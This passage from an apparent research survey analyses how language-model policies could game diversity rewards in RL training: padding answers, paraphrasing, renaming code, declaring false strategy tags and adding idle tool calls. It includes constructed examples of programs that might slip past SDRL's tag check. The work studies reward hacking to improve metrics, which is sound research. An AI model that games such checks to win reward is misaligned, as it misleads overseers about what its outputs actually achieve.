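The padded answers that Chen and colleagues found were correct, so they would have passed DIVER's gate. The gate prevents a model from giving up correctness to be different, but when all eight responses are correct, a padded one can still stand out. Something other than the gate must explain why response length did not explode when DIVER used it.

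Clipping is a plausible explanation. In a later measurement, the trained DIVER model's responses had an average textual diversity of 0.702, above the 0.65 limit. Once a response reaches the limit, more padding can't increase its bonus on that measure. Average equational diversity was 0.477, so extra formulas could still increase the bonus. The four variants differ in which responses receive the bonus and whether long responses lose reward, so they don't isolate the effect of clipping.

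The tasks also differed in response length. A GSM8K answer may take only a few lines, so a short extra passage can change a large part of its embedding. DIVER's responses averaged about 1,600 to 1,800 tokens in the main experiments, so doubling one would take more than 1,500 tokens of filler. A few stray sentences at the end would earn very little reward, so training would have less to reinforce.

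GSM8K is also easier. A model that Chen and colleagues trained without the diversity term answered 76.8% of the test problems correctly on a single attempt. At that level of accuracy, all four responses in a group would be correct at least 35% of the time ($0.768^4 \approx 0.35$), if attempts at the same problem are independent. Responses in those groups would differ only in their diversity scores. The DIVER model's average on six harder benchmarks rose from 26.7% to 43.1%, so correctness probably decided more of its comparisons.

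How a checker finds the final answer may also matter. Chen and colleagues' example about Bobby contains two marked answers, first 5 and then 14. To give the response the outcome reward, the checker presumably accepted the first. A checker that reads the last marked answer would have discouraged this kind of padding, but it would not have detected the unfinished question about powers of 5.

The two findings come from different kinds of evidence. Chen and colleagues read responses and found irrelevant text. The comparison of DIVER's variants uses response length and test accuracy, which would reveal heavy padding but could miss a few unnecessary sentences. Hu and colleagues also had a language model rank responses from five models on completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency. DIVER's response ranked first or tied for first on 76.4% of problems. Heavy padding should have counted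 against it on relevance and efficiency, so this is some evidence that DIVER's responses contained little padding.

### A gate combined with embedding novelty

A closer comparison with Chen and colleagues comes from a separate group, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*. Their method also trains on mathematical problems with an outcome reward, and it uses the same embedding model as DQO, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It gives response $y$ the novelty bonus

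$$r_{\text{int}}(y) = I(\text{correct}) \cdot \left(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z')\right),$$

where $z$ is the response's embedding and $\Phi(x)$ holds embeddings of other responses to the same problem. A response earns a large bonus only if it is correct and far from its nearest neighbour.

ExTra adds the bonus after GRPO has standardised the correctness rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't magnify a tiny difference in novelty. But a policy can still benefit from padding. In the constructed example, a padded correct answer would receive 0.5, compared with 0 for an exact duplicate.

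With the novelty bonus alone, average single-attempt accuracy across six benchmarks rose by 4.0 points, and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 4.2 points. As with DQO, irrelevant endings can't explain these gains, so the bonus seems to have encouraged some useful variety.

Hu and colleagues also varied the weight of the bonus in the full ExTra method, which can restart failed attempts from a promising intermediate step:

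| Novelty weight | Correct on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1.0 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5.0 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

With the novelty bonus weighted at 5.0, the model did worse than with no bonus, even though the gate still withheld the bonus from wrong answers. The gate therefore doesn't make a large bonus safe. It's impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether the model had started to pad its answers or was harmed in some other way.

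ExTra allowed up to 4,096 tokens per training response, which may have made padding less effective than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because a longer solution needs more filler to change its embedding. If the embedding model processed only the start of a long response, filler at the end would have had no effect.

Comparing only the start of each response excludes filler at the end, but it also excludes differences that appear late in a solution, and a model could still put its padding at the beginning. In the DIVER experiments, Hu and colleagues tested such comparisons for a different purpose, to find out how much text the diversity measures should cover. They computed diversity from the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens and from whole responses, and whole responses gave the best performance.

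### Extra names in short stories

Stories have no correct answer to check, and a longer story can contain more real content. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) trained language models to write ten different stories for each prompt. Its method, DivLM, rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named entities, including the main characters. A story receives the diversity reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold. In the final experiments, a story had to pass at least two of three checks: that it followed the prompt, was complete, and contained no commentary about itself.

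For a story with the set of names $\mathcal{Q}_i$, the named-entity reward is

$$R_{\text{ne}}(o_i) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}_i|}\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{Q}_i}\frac{g(\nu)-1}{G-1}\right)^h,$$

where $g(\nu)$ is the number of stories that contain the name $\nu$. A name that appears in all $G$ stories adds 1 to the sum, and a name that appears in only one adds 0. The exponent $h$, which was 5 in the final experiments, makes the reward drop sharply as names overlap.

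A model could exploit this formula by adding names, even though it measures the share of names that overlap rather than the number of names. Suppose a story has four names that also appear in the other nine stories. The expression in brackets is $1 - 4/4 = 0$. If the model adds a guest list of 12 unique names, the value rises to $1 - 4/16 = 0.75$, although the same four characters still do the same things.

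Solati Dehkordi and Lampos anticipated this and capped the denominator at $u$, the number of names expected from the original model. If $u$ is 8, the guest list raises the expression only to $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$, and the exponent reduces the final reward to about 0.03. Adding four names would have the same effect as adding 12. They also give a story without names the average score of the stories that have them, to avoid rewarding the model merely for adding or removing names.

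With the cap, extra names beyond $u$ don't raise the reward, but they don't lower it either. A penalty on the number of names would lower it, but would also penalize stories that need a large cast. Neither rule prevents renaming, which adds no length. Replacing the four shared names with unique ones raises the reward to its maximum of 1 without changing the plot.

For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two trained models, the average named-entity reward rose from 0.581 to 0.902. Much of the increase came before reinforcement learning, when further training on novels and stories raised the average to 0.788. These figures alone don't show whether the casts differed or only their names did.

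Human ratings give better evidence that the stories differed. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. DivLM scored 3.872 for diversity, compared with 2.823 for Chen and colleagues' DQO and 2.950 for DDPO, which weights training by the distance between embeddings. The ratings cover the whole DivLM method, so they don't show how much the named-entity reward contributed.

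The automatic embedding measure ranked the methods differently from human raters. DDPO had the highest average cosine distance, 0.236 against DivLM's 0.226, but only 1.7% of its stories were complete and about 60% contained commentary about the story. This commentary may well have increased the distances, although Solati Dehkordi and Lampos didn't test this. They suggest that raters may also give lower diversity scores to poorly written stories, which would explain part of the difference between the raters' scores and the embedding measure.

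### When length is a real difference

Longer output isn't always padding. The coin problem from GSM8K is a useful example. Gretchen has 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins, and the task is to find the total. Possible responses include:

- **Terse:** $70 - 30 = 40$ and $70 + 40 = 110$.
- **Explanatory:** the same two calculations, with a sentence on why each is needed.
- **Checked:** the same calculations, followed by a check that 70 is 30 more than 40.
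- **Another method:** $2 \times 70 - 30 = 110$.
- **Padded:** the terse answer, followed by a question about powers of 5.

Most people would say the terse and explanatory responses use the same method, though a teacher might want to keep both. The checked response is a borderline case, since the extra step could catch a mistake. The fourth response uses a different method, but it is about as long as the terse one, so a length descriptor would probably put the two in the same cell.

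Whether a difference in length matters depends on what the extra text does and what the archive is for. With programs, an experimenter can delete the extra code and run both versions on the same inputs. Deleting an unused function won't change the output, but deleting code that handles malformed input will if the tests include such input.

Deletion is less reliable for a language model's reasoning. The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so text that looks unnecessary to a reader may have helped the model reach the answer. Text after the final answer is easier to judge because it can't have contributed to that answer. A short explanation there may still help a reader, but a new question about powers of 5 doesn't.

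If users want both terse and explanatory solutions, the archive can have one axis for length, divided into a few wide intervals, and a separate descriptor for strategy. One strategy could then fill both a terse cell and an explanatory cell, and readers of the results could still count it as one strategy. This works only if length doesn't also affect the strategy descriptor. An experimenter can pad a stored solution to see whether its strategy label changes, or correct for length after the search. For agents that act through tools, the same check would use extra steps instead of extra words.

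## Changes of format, wording and declared strategy

A policy can also change its descriptor without making its output longer. It can reword or reformat an answer, rename or reorder the parts of a program, or label the same method as a different one. Which of these edits works depends on whether the descriptor is computed from the words, the code or the label.

### The same content in different words

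Research on text generation distinguishes form diversity (variety in how something is said) from content diversity (variety in what is said). For example, "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" share no words, but as answers to the question of what a latecomer has missed, they have nearly the same content.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) designed an early test of whether diversity metrics can distinguish differences in wording from differences in content. A person or a model writes sets of responses under a setting that controls diversity, and the metric scores each set. The test result is the rank correlation between score and setting, which is 1 if they always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated.

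In one version, the setting was the sampling temperature of a language model, which makes unlikely words more or less probable. In the other, crowd workers each wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure, then rephrased one of those responses five times, keeping its meaning. A metric of content diversity should score the five different responses higher than the five rephrasings.

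| Metric | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with content diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct n-grams | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 |
| Sentence embeddings (Sentence-BERT) | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

The ranges cover three tasks: ending a story, replying to an online comment and completing a three-word prompt. The n-gram metric followed temperature more closely than people did. Tevet and Berant conclude from this that temperature mainly changes form. The n-gram metric did much worse than people on content, and embeddings fell in between.

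They also released a harder set of examples, chosen so that the n-gram metric had no correlation with content diversity. Every embedding-based metric did substantially worse on this set, so part of their earlier success probably came from differences in wording that happened to accompany differences in content. Researchers still use these examples, but *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) identifies a confound. Many of the low-diversity sets paraphrase an unusually dramatic story ending, which can mislead metrics based on how surprising a text is.

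### Newer tests on sentences

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested 12 metrics on sets of four sentences that must all use the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and damaged others by shuffling the words within each sentence.

The table gives average scores for sentences from GPT-4-turbo. Self-BLEU is an n-gram measure, reversed here so that higher means more diverse. Chamfer distance is the average embedding distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour. The two measures use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

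| Set of four sentences | Self-BLEU diversity | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 20.1 |
| Two sentences, each with one paraphrase | 64.2 | 3.1 |
| Words shuffled at random | 96.8 | 21.3 |
| Grammatical nonsense | 81.0 | 35.2 |

Replacing half the set with paraphrases cut the Chamfer distance by 85% but the n-gram score by only 19%. Shuffling produced the highest n-gram score, although it adds no ideas. It had little effect on the embedding scores, but nonsense scored much higher on them than sensible sentences did. A correctness gate would exclude nonsense where a task has a check, but not paraphrases.

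Zhang and colleagues compared the metrics on a larger scale, using GPT-4o's diversity ratings as the reference. On pairs of damaged sets, this n-gram score agreed with GPT-4o on which set was more diverse only 27.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Chamfer distance and the 50% expected from guessing. On a sample of undamaged sets, GPT-4o's choices matched those of human annotators 80.6% of the time. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so the reference is imperfect too.

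N-gram descriptors also saturate early. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative writing with evolved prompts, n-gram scores were already close to their maximum for sets that a judge model rated 2 or 3 out of 5 for diversity, while embedding distance kept rising through all five levels. Near its maximum, an n-gram descriptor can barely distinguish a set of reworded answers from a set of different ones.

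### Rewording a mathematical solution

These results favour embeddings, and *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) likewise describes non-embedding measures as capturing only surface variation. But two solutions to the same maths problem have the same subject even when their methods differ, so embeddings of their meaning may not distinguish the methods.

In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' judgments with two measures of distance between solutions, one based on pairs of consecutive words and one on embeddings. The annotators decided whether the solutions in each of 80 pairs, all correct and drawn from 20 problems, used the same approach. Two solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry.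 Both measures sometimes placed two solutions with the same approach farther apart than two with different approaches.

They traced the errors to two causes. The first is text that most correct solutions share, such as the restated problem and the standard setup. On the median problem, 61.2% of the words overlapped, and both distances separated approaches less well where the overlap was high. The second is paraphrase. When they rewrote solutions locally, for example by changing $y = mx + b$ to $mx - y + b = 0$, pairs with the same approach ended up farther apart than original pairs with different approaches. Changing the overall presentation as well, for example from verbose to compact, increased the distances only slightly more.

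Small changes in wording and notation were therefore enough to reverse the ranking. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of layout, because the rewritten layouts also had new wording.

A larger comparison tested five diversity metrics on sets of four solutions, which a judge model grouped by approach. The metrics were good at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. These harder distinctions are the ones that matter in a growing archive, because the search has to determine whether a candidate adds a method to the several already stored.

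### Retesting two diversity rewards

Lee and colleagues used the same judge to check whether training for diversity produces more approaches. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 with DQO, which rewards embedding diversity, and with the two forms of DIVER, which reward differences in text or in equations. They then estimated the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

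| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO without a diversity reward | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual diversity | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equational diversity | 1.88 | 1.57 |

All the trained models used fewer approaches than their base model. Plain GRPO accounts for much of that loss, so it is a fairer baseline than the base model for judging the diversity rewards. Compared with plain GRPO, two of the three diversity rewards slightly increased the number of approaches in the smaller model, and all three reduced it in the larger one. Lee and colleagues report that these methods preserved scores on the measures used in training even as the number of approaches fell.

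This is close to descriptor gaming as defined here, because training maintained the descriptor while strategies narrowed. It is weaker evidence that the reward caused the narrowing, because plain GRPO also reduces the number of approaches.

Hu and colleagues, who created DIVER, had been more favourable, writing that their diversity measures capture improvements in reasoning quality, "not merely surface-level variations". Their evidence was that a judge model ranked DIVER's responses highly. The two findings are compatible, because a model can write clearer and more complete solutions while using fewer methods, and ranking single responses by quality would reveal only the improvement.

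### Separating style from the rest of an embedding

Experimenters sometimes want differences in style. In automated red teaming, a model learns to write test inputs that expose another model's failures. Inputs with the same goal can be useful if they differ in style or tactics, because the tested model may handle one and fail on another.

Distance between whole embeddings mixes goal and style. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separated them by projection. They embedded an example for each goal in a training batch and found the subspace that these embeddings span. With a basis of that subspace as the columns of $Q$, the projection onto it is

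$$P = Q(Q^\top Q)^{-1}Q^\top.$$

Subtracting this projection from an input's embedding $\phi$ leaves the part they call style:

$$\phi_{\text{style}} = \phi - \phi P.$$

The diversity reward is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new input's style vector and those of earlier attempts.

For example, suppose two inputs have embeddings proportional to $3g + u_1$ and $3g + u_2$, where $g$ is their shared goal, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their styles, and the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The full embeddings have a cosine similarity of $9/10$, so their cosine distance is 0.1. After the projection removes $g$, the distance is 1.

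Beutel and colleagues compared training on the full embedding with training on the style part alone, averaging three runs of each. On one task, the style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, while overall diversity stayed at 0.20. On the other, style diversity rose from 0.38 to 0.48 and overall diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.14. The runs varied a lot, but the direction was the same on both tasks. The two measures thus captured mostly different things, and a report of overall diversity alone would have shown no benefit.

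A baseline that rewarded inputs for differing from earlier ones scored fairly well on the diversity measures, but Beutel and colleagues found its outputs "fairly uniform to the human eye". They also penalised length to discourage padding.

An archive of strategies would need the opposite projection, which removes style and keeps method. An experimenter could embed several paraphrases of each solution, find the directions in which the paraphrases differ, and subtract those. This would work well only if wording and method occupied separate directions. Tevet and Berant note that it is almost impossible to change the content of a text without changing its form, so subtracting wording would probably remove some of the method too. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so if most of an embedding has been subtracted, small leftover differences count as much as large ones.

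### Renaming and reordering code

In code, a policy can change the text even more freely, because renaming most variables doesn't affect what the program does. The line `total = price * quantity` has five tokens and four pairs of adjacent tokens. Renaming its variables to get `a = b * c` keeps the calculation the same but changes all four pairs, since each contains a variable name, so the two lines share no two-token sequence.

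Moving code changes some measures much more than others. Suppose a program has 150 lines, and an edit moves a 50-line function from the top to the bottom without affecting how the program runs. An edit distance that counts inserted, deleted and replaced lines is 100, for 50 deletions and 50 insertions. A measure that compares short sequences of tokens changes little, because the move breaks only the sequences at the edges of the function.

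| Constructed edit | Lines of code | Edit distance | Shared n-grams | Syntax-tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename every variable | Same | Large change | Few remain | Same |
| Move a function | Same | Large change | Nearly all remain | Same |
| Rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop | May change | Changes | Some remain | Usually changes |

All three edits can make a program look novel in an archive with an edit-distance axis, such as the one in *RankEvolve*. Renaming and moving don't change the line count, so they could spread one algorithm along that axis even if a second axis or a penalty controlled program length. A language model often changes the names and order anyway when it rewrites a program.

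Comparing syntax trees with the names removed would catch the renaming, and running both programs on the same inputs helps with all three edits. But identical outputs don't prove that two programs use the same method, since merge sort and quicksort return the same sorted list.

Order can also be part of the strategy. A program that runs a quick test before a slow one may give the same answers as one that runs them in the opposite order, but finish much faster. A descriptor that ignored order would hide this difference, which many programmers would care about.

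Names also affect embeddings through their meaning. A function called `local_search` will probably have a different embedding from the same function called `solve`. The name `local_search` describes a method that the function may or may not use.

### Rewarding a strategy that the policy declares

Some systems ask for such a claim directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, trained language models to solve optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of places. Their method, Strategy-Diverse Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), requires each response to begin with one of three strategy tags and to end with a Python program:

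- **Solver-integrated reasoning:** write the problem as equations and pass it to Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program.
- **Exact combinatorial algorithm:** use a procedure suited to the problem, such as dynamic programming, without a general solver.
- **Heuristic search:** look for a good solution by a method that doesn't guarantee the best one.

Responses that reach the same result can still use different strategies. In one example, the trained model had to plan the shortest tour of five museum exhibits. One response used the Gurobi solver, another tried all 24 possible orders, and a third improved a random tour step by step. All three found the optimal length of 310.6 metres.

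SDRL rewards rare tags among the correct responses to a problem. If $N$ responses are correct and a share $p_s$ of them declare strategy $s$, each response with that tag receives

$$R_{\text{macro}} = \frac{-\ln p_s}{\ln N}.$$

The numerator is the self-information of the tag, which measures how surprising the tag is. Dividing by $\ln N$ keeps the reward between 0 and 1. A response gets no bonus if it is wrong or if it is the only correct one.

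Suppose that 8 rollouts are correct and all use the same exact solver, but one declares "heuristic". Its self-information is $-\ln(1/8) = 2.08$, compared with $-\ln(7/8) = 0.13$ for each of the other seven. Dividing by $\ln 8$ gives rewards of 1 and 0.06. If all eight had declared the solver, every reward would have been 0.

In SDRL this term has a weight of 0.7, so the false tag would earn 0.70 and the accurate ones about 0.04. Each correct response also earns 5 points for format, execution and the right answer, but these cancel out in the group comparison. If the rollouts' rewards don't otherwise differ, GRPO gives the mislabelled one an advantage of 2.65, as in the earlier DIVER example, and each of the others −0.38. Training would reinforce the false tag even though the solution had not changed.

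The incentive would weaken as the false tag spread. With four rollouts under each tag, all eight would receive the same reward, $\ln 2/\ln 8 = 0.33$. A rarity reward therefore pushes towards an even mix of tags, which could look like a balance of strategies on a chart.

### Checking the tag against the program

Zhang and colleagues write that a policy "could in principle" attach a rare tag to a program that uses an exact solver, and they added a check to prevent this. They don't report seeing a policy do so, how many tags the check rejected, or what happened in training without it. SDRL is therefore evidence that the designers of a diversity reward considered false tags a real risk, but not that false tags occurred.

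The check looks for evidence of each strategy. Evidence of a solver must come from the code, such as an import of Gurobi's library or a call to its functions, so mentioning a solver in the explanation doesn't count. Evidence of exact algorithms or heuristic search can come from either the code or the explanation, and includes terms such as "dynamic programming" and "shortest path" for exact algorithms, and "simulated annealing" and "tabu" for heuristic search. A tag must have its own supporting evidence and must not be contradicted by stronger evidence for another strategy.

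In the example with eight rollouts, the check would catch the false tag, because a heuristic response may not contain a solver call. It would remove that rollout from the count of strategies, leaving seven with the same tag and a bonus of 0. Other mismatches would be harder to catch:

| Declared tag | What the check requires | Constructed program that might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | At least one solver call | Dynamic programming, plus a Gurobi model that it never uses |
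| Exact algorithm | No solver call, and no more heuristic than algorithmic evidence | Simulated annealing, with an explanation full of terms from exact algorithms |
| Heuristic search | No solver call, and at least one heuristic term | A search of every possible route, described as "local search" |

The check distinguishes solver calls from other strategies fairly reliably because it depends on what the code contains. It relies much more on vocabulary to separate exact algorithms from heuristics, and even an honest response can contain misleading words. The museum response that tried all 24 orders also explained that larger problems usually need dynamic programming. That term counts as evidence for an exact algorithm, although the program didn't use dynamic programming.

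The rules can also reject correct tags. Some heuristic methods call a solver to improve one part of a solution at a time, and the check would treat these methods as mislabelled. The rules also count "greedy" as evidence for an exact algorithm, but on many problems a greedy method gives only an approximate answer.

A rejected response loses its diversity bonus but keeps its other rewards. If every honest response in a group uses the same strategy, the honest bonus is also 0, so trying a false tag doesn't lower the policy's reward. A penalty for mismatches would change that, but it would also penalize honest hybrid methods that the rules misclassify. Tracing which functions a program calls while it runs would be a stronger check than searching for words, since unused functions and comments would not appear in the trace.

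The results suggest that SDRL's reward did more than change labels. On four benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts without a diversity reward, 61.5% with the tag reward, and 62.3% with the complete reward. Neither false tags nor padding can explain these gains, but some false tags could have coexisted with a real increase in variety.

The second part of the complete reward, weighted 0.3, favours unusual running times among correct programs with the same tag. Running time is harder to fake with words, but a pause or an unnecessary import can still change it without changing the algorithm. SDRL groups running times on a logarithmic scale with a neighbourhood width of 0.25. If the logarithm is natural, a difference of about 28% is enough to separate two isolated groups, which is less than 6 milliseconds for a program that takes 20 milliseconds.

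Zhang and colleagues checked whether this reward had led the model to write slow programs. On the hardest benchmark, the slowest tenth of correct programs took at least 84.5 seconds after training, compared with 150.4 seconds before. On the other six benchmarks, typical times rose slightly but stayed below a tenth of a second. This is good evidence against deliberate delays of several seconds. But programs with different running times may still have used the same method, because differences of a few milliseconds would be enough to earn the bonus on easy problems.

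### Declaring a change of approach within one answer

Such claims can also appear in the middle of a policy's reasoning. In *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to insert one marker when it changes its line of reasoning and another when it reaches a possible answer. Their reward counts both markers up to a limit and adds credit for distinct answers and for correct ones.

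The formula gives a marker the same credit whether it is followed by a new method or by the old method in new words. The limit caps what a policy can gain from empty markers but doesn't eliminate the gain. The bonus also has no correctness gate, so a response with a wrong final answer can receive it. Liang and colleagues report that in further analyses the reward was resistant to repeated markers and responsive to real shifts in reasoning, but their check concerns shifts within a single response. Eight responses could each move from algebra to geometry at the same point, earn full credit for their markers, and still give an archive only one strategy.

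## Useless tool calls and idle actions

Descriptors built on the record of an agent's tool use avoid some of the problems with wording and labels, because rewriting an explanation doesn't change how many files the agent opened. But the agent can raise that count by opening files it doesn't need, and many tool calls use few resources and are safe to repeat. An idle action is one that leaves the task as it was and returns a result the agent never uses.

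### What moves each kind of tally

Designers can summarise the same list of actions in several ways, and each summary responds to different idle actions.

| Descriptor | What it records | What moves it without a new strategy | What leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action counts | How often each type of action occurs | Any extra call | A different order |
| Action shares | The proportion of each type | Extra calls in a different mix | Extra calls in the same mix |
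| Transitions | Which type of action follows which | Reordering independent calls | Opening a different file with the same type of call |
| Visited locations | How moves are divided among places | A detour to a place the task doesn't need | Any action other than moving |

Suppose an agent repairs a program with 4 searches, 4 file reads and 2 edits. If directory listings are the fourth type of action, its shares are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0). Now suppose the agent also lists directories ten times and ignores the results. The shares become (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5), and the descriptor has moved by

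$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.58,$$

although the solution is the same.

Fewer listings also move the descriptor. If idle calls of a new type make up a share $w$ of all calls, the descriptor moves by $w\sqrt{1 + \|p\|^2}$, where $p$ holds the original shares. One ignored listing moves it by 0.11 and three move it by 0.27. That is almost as far as the 0.28 produced by replacing two of the four searches with file reads, which could reflect a real change in how the agent finds the fault.

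An agent can change a descriptor based on transitions without making any extra calls. If it makes four searches, then four reads, then two edits, the ten calls contain nine transitions. If it instead reads each file right after the search that found it, the action shares stay the same, but the transition shares move by 0.67. Both orders lead to the same edits for the same reasons if the searches don't depend on what the agent reads, though some people would see two working styles.

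### Looking around as an archive axis

Xu and colleagues archive planning prompts on a grid with ten intervals per axis. One axis, which they call interaction intensity, is the share of actions that gather information. Suppose a prompt leads to 100 actions, 20 of which gather information. If a new sentence in the prompt adds 25 unnecessary looks around the room, the share rises from 0.20 to $45/125 = 0.36$, which moves the prompt to a different cell.

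The quality score combines success with efficiency, so the extra looking would lower it, but a weaker policy can still fill an empty cell. Pointless looking can also lower the prompt's position on the other axis, goal-directedness, which gives it another way to reach a new cell.

Idle actions could do further harm when the agent uses the archive. If the agent makes no progress for ten steps, the system returns to the last checkpoint and switches to the untried policy farthest away in descriptor space. This rule favours extreme policies, and a policy can easily become extreme by looking constantly, so a stalled agent could end up with the same plan as before plus more looking.

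In the experiments, switching policies raised success from 31% to 41% when the system ignored behaviour in choosing the next policy, and to 47% when it chose the farthest one in the archive. The difference between 41% and 47% suggests that distance in the archive carried some useful information, but it does not show how many cells held the same plan and differed only in how much the policy looked around.

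### Rewarding varied actions and routes

*Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization* (TJPO), the method in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, turns action tallies into a diversity reward. Fu, Cao and colleagues built it on GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts. The model makes eight attempts at each task. Rollout $i$ receives a credit $c_i$, its average descriptor distance from the other seven, and TJPO adds a standardised version to the advantage, the number that decides how strongly training reinforces each step:

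$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_{i,t} + \lambda\,\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\operatorname{std}(c)}$$

Here $\hat{A}_{i,t}$ is GiGPO's own advantage at step $t$, $\bar{c}$ is the average credit in the group, and $\lambda$ was 0.3 in the main experiments.

Three features of this formula could encourage idle actions. Because it divides by the standard deviation, as in the DIVER example, a rollout that differs from seven identical ones gains the same amount whether it adds one ignored listing or ten. The credit also applies to every step of the rollout, so training reinforces the idle call along with the useful ones. Finally, the formula doesn't require a correct result, so a failed rollout can earn credit for novelty.

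Fu and colleagues tested TJPO with a 7-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld. The table gives results for 128 tasks with eight attempts each. Both diversity scores are average distances between successful attempts at the same task.

| Training | Success | Action-type diversity | Location diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO alone | 91.6% | 0.0495 | 0.0858 |
| TJPO rewarding varied action types | 86.8% | 0.0780 | 0.1002 |
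| TJPO rewarding varied locations | 90.5% | 0.0601 | 0.1316 |

Each reward raised its own descriptor most. Two control runs used the GiGPO model but discouraged it from repeating words while it generated text. Neither diversity score changed much, which fits the idea that rewording alone doesn't change an action tally.

When Fu and colleagues measured diversity by average distance, rewarding diverse action types lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points, and rewarding diverse locations lowered it by about one. When they used a determinant instead, as DQO does, the action-type reward more than doubled action-type diversity without lowering success, while the location reward lowered success to 87.8%. They trained each configuration only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

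They also tested TJPO on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. One descriptor recorded which direction of movement followed which, and rewarding it raised its diversity score from 0.0146 to 0.0675, with a success rate of 84.3%. The other recorded how the agent divided its time among the squares of a 7-by-7 grid. That descriptor's diversity score rose from 0.0092 to 0.0518, with a success rate of 80.6%.

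Both Sokoban descriptors can change without any change in how the agent pushes the boxes. To cross an open floor, an agent can go three squares right and then three up, or alternate right and up. If those moves were the whole trajectory, the direction descriptor would differ by 0.8 between the two routes and the grid descriptor by 0.35. The grid descriptor also reconstructs the agent's position from its moves, with no stated adjustment for walls, so walking into a wall would be recorded as visiting another square unless an earlier step filters out blocked moves.

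### Where the spray bottle came from

Fu and colleagues give complete trajectories for two ALFWorld tasks, so readers can see what the location score measured. In one task, the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. All eight attempts succeeded under both kinds of training.

| Stops before the cabinet | GiGPO attempts | TJPO attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Countertop, then dresser | 7 | 1 |
| Countertop, then toilet | 1 | 4 |
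| Toilet | 0 | 3 |

The location score rose from 0.118 to 0.318, and Fu and colleagues describe the three TJPO routes as three successful strategies. But the agent took the bottle from only two places, the dresser and the toilet. The ratio was seven to one under GiGPO and one to seven under TJPO, so the two sets of attempts are equally diverse by source of the bottle.

Most of the higher score comes from the stop at the countertop. In 12 of the 28 pairs of TJPO attempts, one attempt went directly to the toilet and the other stopped at the countertop first. Each of these pairs has a distance of 0.41, and together they account for 55% of the total distance.

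The new routes dropped a stop and went straight to the right place, which is an improvement rather than padding, and one that a household robot's owner might well care about. But distance is the same in both directions, so adding a fruitless stop would have earned as much credit under this descriptor as removing one.

The other task, cleaning a ladle and returning it to the dining table, gives a clearer example of a new strategy. All eight GiGPO attempts used a ladle from the dining table. Two of the eight TJPO attempts took a different ladle from a countertop. The location score rose from 0 to 0.281, while the average number of actions rose only from 6.00 to 6.25.

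### Checking the number of steps

If idle visits had produced the added diversity, successful attempts would probably have become longer. Fu and colleagues checked this by varying the weight of the location reward.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Success | Location diversity | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.0858 | 9.22 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.0942 | 9.58 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.1316 | 9.69 |
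| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.1356 | 8.12 |

Location diversity rose by 58% between no reward and the largest reward weight, while the mean number of steps fell by 12%. The paper concludes that the gain didn't come from longer interactions. The evidence against simple padding is good for the largest weight, but attempts became slightly longer at the two smaller weights.

Counting steps would reveal added idle actions, but not the replacement of one idle action with another. Suppose every attempt makes three useful stops and one useless one. If one attempt makes its useless stop at the sofa and another at the shelf, their location descriptors differ by 0.35, even though the attempts have the same length and the same useful stops.

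Shorter routes can also raise the score by themselves, because each stop makes up a larger share of the route. Two routes that differ in one stop are 0.47 apart if they have three stops each and 0.71 apart if they have two. This effect may account for part of the diversity at the largest weight, where attempts were shortest.

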